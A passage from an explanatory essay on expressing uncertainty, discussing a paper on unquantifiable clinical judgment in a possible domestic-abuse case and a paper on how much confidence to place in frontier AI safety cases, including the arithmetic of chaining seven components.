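All these displays assume that the answer will turn out to be right or wrong. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that this assumption doesn't fit some of the most important uncertainty in professional work. They accept that it can make sense to tell a doctor that a bacterial infection is 70% likely. Their main example, though, is a patient whose frequent visits with vague and changing complaints might indicate domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to interpret the pattern, what to write in a record that could itself endanger the patient, and whether to ask directly. Reasonable doctors with the same facts can disagree about these decisions.

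The paper warns that if software attaches percentages to whatever it can measure, doctors may lose the habit of noticing what it can't measure. It suggests a prompt that invites the doctor to give the patient more time to talk, and proposes that doctors, ethicists and patient advocates decide together when such prompts appear and how they are worded.

If the software replaces "30%" with "this pattern warrants attention", doctors will probably read very different probabilities into the phrase, and nobody can check afterwards whether it was right. The alert also depends on a hidden numerical threshold that determines which patients trigger it. A hospital could count how many flagged patients later disclosed abuse and how many the software missed.

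But Mandel and Irwin tested words that stood for a probability, and *Beyond Quantification* makes its strongest argument about questions that have no probability to state. "Should I write this down?" has no outcome that could make 0.8 right or wrong, so a confidence number for it fails the event test. It is sensible to separate the factual question in this case from the doctor's decision about what they owe the patient. Whether the patient is being abused is a matter of fact, however hard it is to establish, and a tested figure could help with it. Delacroix and colleagues present an argument without an experiment, so we don't yet know whether their prompts would help doctors ask better questions.

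A different problem arises when there is an event but no series of similar cases to test. Developers of the most advanced AI systems sometimes prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to release. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how confident a reader should be in one part of such an argument. It claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim rests on seven components, such as evidence that monitoring detects new attacks within a day. If all seven must hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires

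$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx 0.993$$

for each component. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for a judgment about attacks that nobody has seen yet, and this is only a small piece of a full safety case. The arithmetic also penalizes thoroughness, because every extra component with any doubt lowers the total. It would be less severe if the argument had several independent ways to support the same claim.

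Barrett and colleagues conclude that such numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument and for asking what would change if one component were weaker, but that they should not be trusted as an overall probability. They recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws in the argument, and that executives see a diagram rating the quality of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and the degree of scientific agreement. They keep a confidence number as a fourth item. In their example the number is low, and they expect an executive who sees it to ask why.
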